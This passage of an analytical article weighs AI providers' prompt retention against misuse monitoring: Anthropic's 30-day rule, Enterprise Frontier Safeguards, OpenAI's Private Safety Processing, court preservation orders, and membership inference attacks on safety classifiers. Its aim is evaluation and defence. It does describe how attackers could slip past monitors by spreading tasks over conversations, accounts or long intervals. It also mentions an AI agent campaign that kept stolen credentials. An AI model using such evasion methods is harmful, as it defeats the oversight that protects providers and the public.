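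The privacy results are more mixed. With nine dummies, GPT-4o mini picked out the real prompt 22.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With 29 dummies, it succeeded 10.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for guessing. It also recovered about half of all prompt tokens, however many dummies there were, but only 10–18% of those in the real endings. The noise evidently hid the openings much less well than the dummies hid the endings. The method always splits a prompt at a fixed point, so a patient's name and diagnosis in the first lines of a letter would get the weaker protection.

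The server also has to do more computation. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens with 24 dummies, processing all the versions separately took 3.87 seconds. Reusing the computation for a shared opening that made up 80% of the prompt cut this to 1.00 second. One version would take about 0.15 seconds at the same rate, so the customer would still use more than six times as much computing power. Liu and colleagues have so far analysed only single prompts. In a longer conversation, the noise could change the same word differently each time, and the model might fail to identify which medicine the nurse is asking about.

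## Does safety monitoring create a privacy exposure of its own?

Hiding a prompt from the provider also hides it from the provider's safety systems. A classifier needs access to a request only long enough to assess it. But a system has to keep some information about earlier conversations to catch someone who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations.

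A company's staff might read or leak any data it keeps, an intruder might steal it, and a court might demand it. Suppose the hospital's assistant summarises 400 letters a day. A provider that deletes each letter after 30 days holds about 12,000 at any time, and one that deletes after 7 days holds about 2,800. The shorter period limits what a thief could take, but it also helps an attacker who works slowly. If the attacker sends one part of a task every ten days, a 30-day log will contain three or four parts, while a 7-day log will contain at most one.

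### Why did Anthropic start keeping prompts for 30 days?

Under zero data retention, a provider promises not to keep prompts and replies after processing a request. Many banks, law firms and healthcare providers had such agreements with Anthropic. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it required customers of either model to accept 30 days of retention, including those using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Customers could keep zero retention for older models. The 30-day rule covers every model that Anthropic considers similarly capable, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six by November.

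Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. It argues that espionage and extortion campaigns may also become visible only when a classifier examines many requests together. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

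Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow", according to a passage from its August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Anthropic probably believes it needs the safeguard if it accepted that risk, but this doesn't show that 30 days is the right period. The published policy doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 30 days over 7 or 90.

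Regulated customers objected to data retention. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their data would violate privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That overstates the law. OpenAI, for example, lets healthcare customers who have signed a special agreement process patient information through eligible services even when it retains the data. But retention does create work and legal risk. Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that a customer who adds another holder of its data has to notify its own clients and update contracts. Some customers are also bound by rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents, and an Anthropic reviewer would not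 be allowed to see it.

### How can a provider search logs that its staff can't read?

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system it said would let it keep offering zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated software that looks for patterns across related interactions while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In a second version, OpenAI stores the text, but the customer controls the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy of them. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and can act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can send OpenAI the text, for instance to appeal.

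Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Customers can keep the logs in their existing cloud storage, under their own keys, access rules and audit records. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen an employee's login. It sends any flags to the customer. Customer-owned storage, customer-controlled keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a hospital that wants all three has to switch on each one.

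| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who controls the keys | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud host | Provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | Customer | Customer | Customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | Customer | Customer | Customer's staff |
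| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | OpenAI | Customer | Customer's staff |

The keys give less protection than the table might suggest. Monitoring software has to decrypt the logs to find patterns in them, so the customer has to give it access. Encryption still protects the text from a thief who copies the storage and from employees without the keys, but not from the monitoring software itself if a mistake or a malicious update makes it send out more than a short alert. The customer therefore still has to trust whoever writes and updates that software.

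The two designs also differ in who can act on an alert. OpenAI receives a signal automatically. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a system in which the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. That should work well when a criminal has stolen a nurse's login, because the hospital wants to know and can ask the nurse. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, or if the culprit worked in the security team. Anthropic's eligibility checks and its real-time classifiers, which still apply to all traffic, reduce this risk but don't remove it.

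Separate storage may also make some campaigns harder to reconstruct. An attacker with logins from five companies would leave only part of the evidence in each company's logs, under separate keys. Both providers say their systems can find patterns across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers.

### What customers could use by late 2026

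Anthropic opened a public beta for eligible customers on 23 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that when Anthropic's software detects a threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or replies. The customer's staff can collect it from their own storage or feed it into their usual security software. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data never leave its environment. As an example of an attack the system should catch, Pogorelec describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

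Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. If the hospital uses Claude through Foundry, it can choose an older model with zero retention, accept 30 days of retention for the newest one, or ask for a temporary exemption. Since September, Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system is ready for them. Anthropic can withdraw this exemption, including in response to misuse. The exemption doesn't cover Mythos, and 30 days remains the default, so CX Today's headline that Anthropic dropped the requirement overstates the change.

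The exemption is a little hard to reconcile with Anthropic's original case for retention. Anthropic had said that detecting sophisticated attacks requires stored data, and that some misuse involves logins stolen from enterprise customers. An exempt bank's logins are no harder to steal now than they were in June. Anthropic may have judged that these customers have good security, or that losing them would be too expensive. Either way, it accepted weaker monitoring of these customers for several months.

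OpenAI planned to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that until the paper appeared, no outsider could check the central claim that software tracks patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the text. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to that white paper and lists zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option. To use it, customers must set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. Experts can look for flaws in the design by reading a white paper, but they would need access to the running system to confirm that OpenAI built it that way.

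Both systems are for businesses. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT on a Free, Go, Plus or Pro plan, and Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations before June. The symptoms a patient describes to a consumer chatbot may therefore be less protected from the provider's staff than the same symptoms in the hospital's letter. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, ask whether the makers of consumer chatbots can and should adopt an architecture like Meta's Private Processing, which keeps some AI conversations unreadable even to Meta. They also consider the safety and liability questions that arise when a provider can't see what its model tells people.

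### How zero is zero data retention?

OpenAI's promise has an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material, so it scans every image a customer sends. It keeps any image its classifier flags, and a person reviews it, even when the customer has zero data retention. The exception is narrow and easy to defend, but the classifier could mistakenly flag a clinical photograph from a children's hospital, and a reviewer at OpenAI would then see it.

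OpenAI can also exclude a particular customer's use of a model from zero retention after notifying the customer in writing. Under Private Retention, it then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and people can't review those logs unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can store content that its classifiers flag and have employees read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. For the hospital, zero data retention is therefore a default that OpenAI can change after giving notice.

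Ordinary product features create more exceptions. If the hospital uploads its old letters to OpenAI as files, or uses them in a fine-tuning job, OpenAI stores the data until someone deletes it. Anthropic likewise keeps uploaded files regardless of the customer's retention agreement, and it may hold cached data for up to 24 hours when a customer asks for replies in a fixed format.

OpenAI's prompt cache can also store encrypted numbers that the model computed from a prompt, for up to 24 hours. Researchers have reconstructed text from a model's hidden states, so these numbers might reveal what the prompt said. The encryption and short lifetime make this a small exposure compared with a month of readable logs, but a hospital whose prompts are cached this way could not accurately promise patients that "nothing is stored."

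### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can also force a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. Those users weren't parties to the lawsuit, and most of their conversations had nothing to do with newspapers.

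OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld it. The obligation to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement that the magistrate judge approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case. In a later dispute, the court ordered it to give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names doesn't reliably prevent someone from working out who wrote a text, as Lermen and colleagues showed for online posts.

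The order did not affect business customers who used OpenAI's programming interface with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of their prompts to preserve. The best practical argument for zero retention is that a provider can't hand over prompts it never stored, whereas a 30-day deletion policy protects them only if no court orders their preservation within the 30 days.

The same argument counts against part of Anthropic's description of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. CX Today quotes the company as saying the system gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That may well be true with respect to Anthropic's staff, but a copy of the letter remains in the hospital's own cloud account, where an intruder could steal it and a court could order the hospital to produce it. The hospital probably keeps the original letter anyway, so the copy adds little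 exposure. But a bank whose employees use an assistant to think through a takeover would create records that might not otherwise exist.

Investigating alerts also gives new people a reason to read the text. A Safety Case contains no prompts, so a security analyst investigating one has to open the conversation. In a hospital, that analyst may never have needed to read patients' letters before. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer has to staff the alert queue. If a monitor wrongly flagged one session in 1,000, a hospital with 400 sessions a day would get a false alarm every two or three days, while a bank with 400,000 would have 400 to check each day.

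### Can a safety classifier reveal whose conversations trained it?

A provider that trains a safety classifier on user conversations can expose some of those users even if it deletes every log on time. This matters most for classifiers that detect users in distress, because realistic training examples come from people who were describing a crisis. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of whether an outsider could tell which conversations a safety classifier was trained on.

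The attacker in this study has a copy of a conversation and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The attacker sends it to the classifier, observes the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, and compares that with the probability from a reference classifier trained on other data:

score = log(target's probability) − log(reference's probability)

If both classifiers assign a 99% probability that an openly suicidal message is unsafe, the score is 0 and the attacker learns nothing. But if the reference assigns the correct label for an ambiguous conversation a probability of only 50%, while the target assigns it 90%, the score is about 0.59. The target was probably trained on this conversation, because there is no other good explanation for its high confidence.

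Earlier attacks tried every candidate conversation. Hughes and colleagues instead trained a third classifier on separate data and used it to select the conversations whose correct label was hardest to predict. They tested the method on four open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using public datasets of toxic requests, jailbreaks, emotional-support chats and therapy transcripts.

The attack on the distress classifier identified 19% of the training conversations while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. That is 3.5 times the rate of the best earlier method, which must have found about 5.4%, hardly better than flagging 5% at random. The 19% seems to apply to the ambiguous conversations the attack selects, so the share of all training data at risk would be lower. But the people in those conversations showed distress that was hard to recognise, and others may not have known about it.

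In a separate test, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise posts from a Reddit forum about depression. The attack ranked a post from the training data above one that wasn't 86.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 65% for the standard method and 50% for guessing. LoRA, the training method that made other fine-tuned models much harder to attack, gave less protection here. It protected the easy examples well but left many of the ambiguous ones exposed.

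An attacker can do this only if they already have the text of the conversation and the classifier returns its probabilities. A commercial chat service usually shows users only that it has blocked a request, which reveals much less. A company that publishes its classifier for others to download, or sells access to its scores, would be much more exposed. The exposure also depends on the training data. Anthropic's classifiers against weapons of mass destruction learn mostly from examples that Claude wrote, which don't come from real people. Hughes and colleagues argue that such examples aren't enough for detecting a mental health crisis, and that developers need authentic ones.

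The researchers looked for a way to delete the vulnerable conversations before training, but found nothing in the content that reliably set them apart. Adding random noise to the classifier's scores worked better. A little noise reduced the attack's success rate by 2 to 5 percentage points and lowered accuracy by less than one point. More noise reduced the success rate from 87% to 70% for the smallest model. If the service added new noise to each query, an attacker who could submit the same conversation 100 times and average the scores would cut the noise to about a tenth. The service would therefore also have to limit repeated queries or return the same noisy score each time.

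How developers handle rare examples also makes a large difference. Copying each distressed conversation four times, to make up for having few of them, raised the attack's success by 14 points. Including paraphrases instead lowered it by 8 to 10 points and, unusually, also made the classifier more accurate, although the researchers tested this only on the two smallest models.

### Is it worth letting the provider keep the text?

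The best argument for provider-held logs is that nobody knows in advance what they will need to look for. Because Anthropic still had the transcripts, it could find the break-in that its first search had missed, and check the contractor traffic that its biological classifiers had not covered. Those were the company's own records, but the same reasoning applies to customers' records. An investigator who has only a list of alert categories can't go back and check a conversation for something the alerts didn't cover. A provider's reviewers also see attacks on many customers, so they should recognise a new technique sooner than one hospital's IT department.

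A log of everything that thousands of companies send to an AI model is a very attractive target for attackers, and almost all of it concerns people who have done nothing wrong. The customer can often judge a flagged conversation better than the model's developer can. For example, a hospital knows whether it hired someone to test its defences last week, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess. Strict retention rules could also make customers less safe if they drive them to a model with weaker safeguards.

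Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says the disagreement is about who holds the evidence. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he says that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something, and that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer but does not remove it. Anthropic's later change fits this account. Twelve weeks after introducing its 30-day rule, it announced a design in which customers hold the evidence, so it evidently no longer thought it had to hold the text itself. That arrangement seems better for large customers with their own security teams, but less obviously right for a small clinic that has nobody to read the alerts.

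### What would test the vendors' claims?

OpenAI and Anthropic each claim that their staff can't read the text and that their software still catches misuse spread over many sessions. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other, since a monitor that examined nothing would be perfectly private but would catch no misuse.

To test the privacy claim, outsiders would have to examine the software, how keys are handled and how updates reach the system. Reviews of private AI services on protected hardware are a useful model. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of a service that Meta had designed so that even Meta couldn't read users' messages. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them severe enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy guarantees. One lesson was that the protected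 software shouldn't trust data left out of the checksum that a user's device uses to confirm which code a server is running, because that data could come from an attacker.

Readers of such a review also need to know what it left out. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute. It examined the overall architecture, the encrypted channels and the AI chips, but excluded one of the underlying hardware platforms and the phone apps that connect to the service. A review also describes the system only as it was at the time. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that encryption and verifiable software can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved challenges.

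Testing the safety claim would require a different experiment. Testers could stage a few hundred simulated campaigns, some in one account and others spread over several accounts and weeks, and mix them with ordinary traffic. They could then compare how many campaigns three arrangements detect: screening single requests, automated monitoring of customer-held logs, and provider-held logs with human review. If the last two performed about equally well, a provider would have little reason to keep the text. Varying the retention window from 7 to 90 days would show whether 30 days is a sensible choice. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so customers can't yet tell how much safety they would gain or lose.

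Outside groups are starting to get the access such an experiment would require. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. A test of Private Safety Processing would fit into that work, especially if the assessors could choose the simulated attacks and publish how many the system missed.
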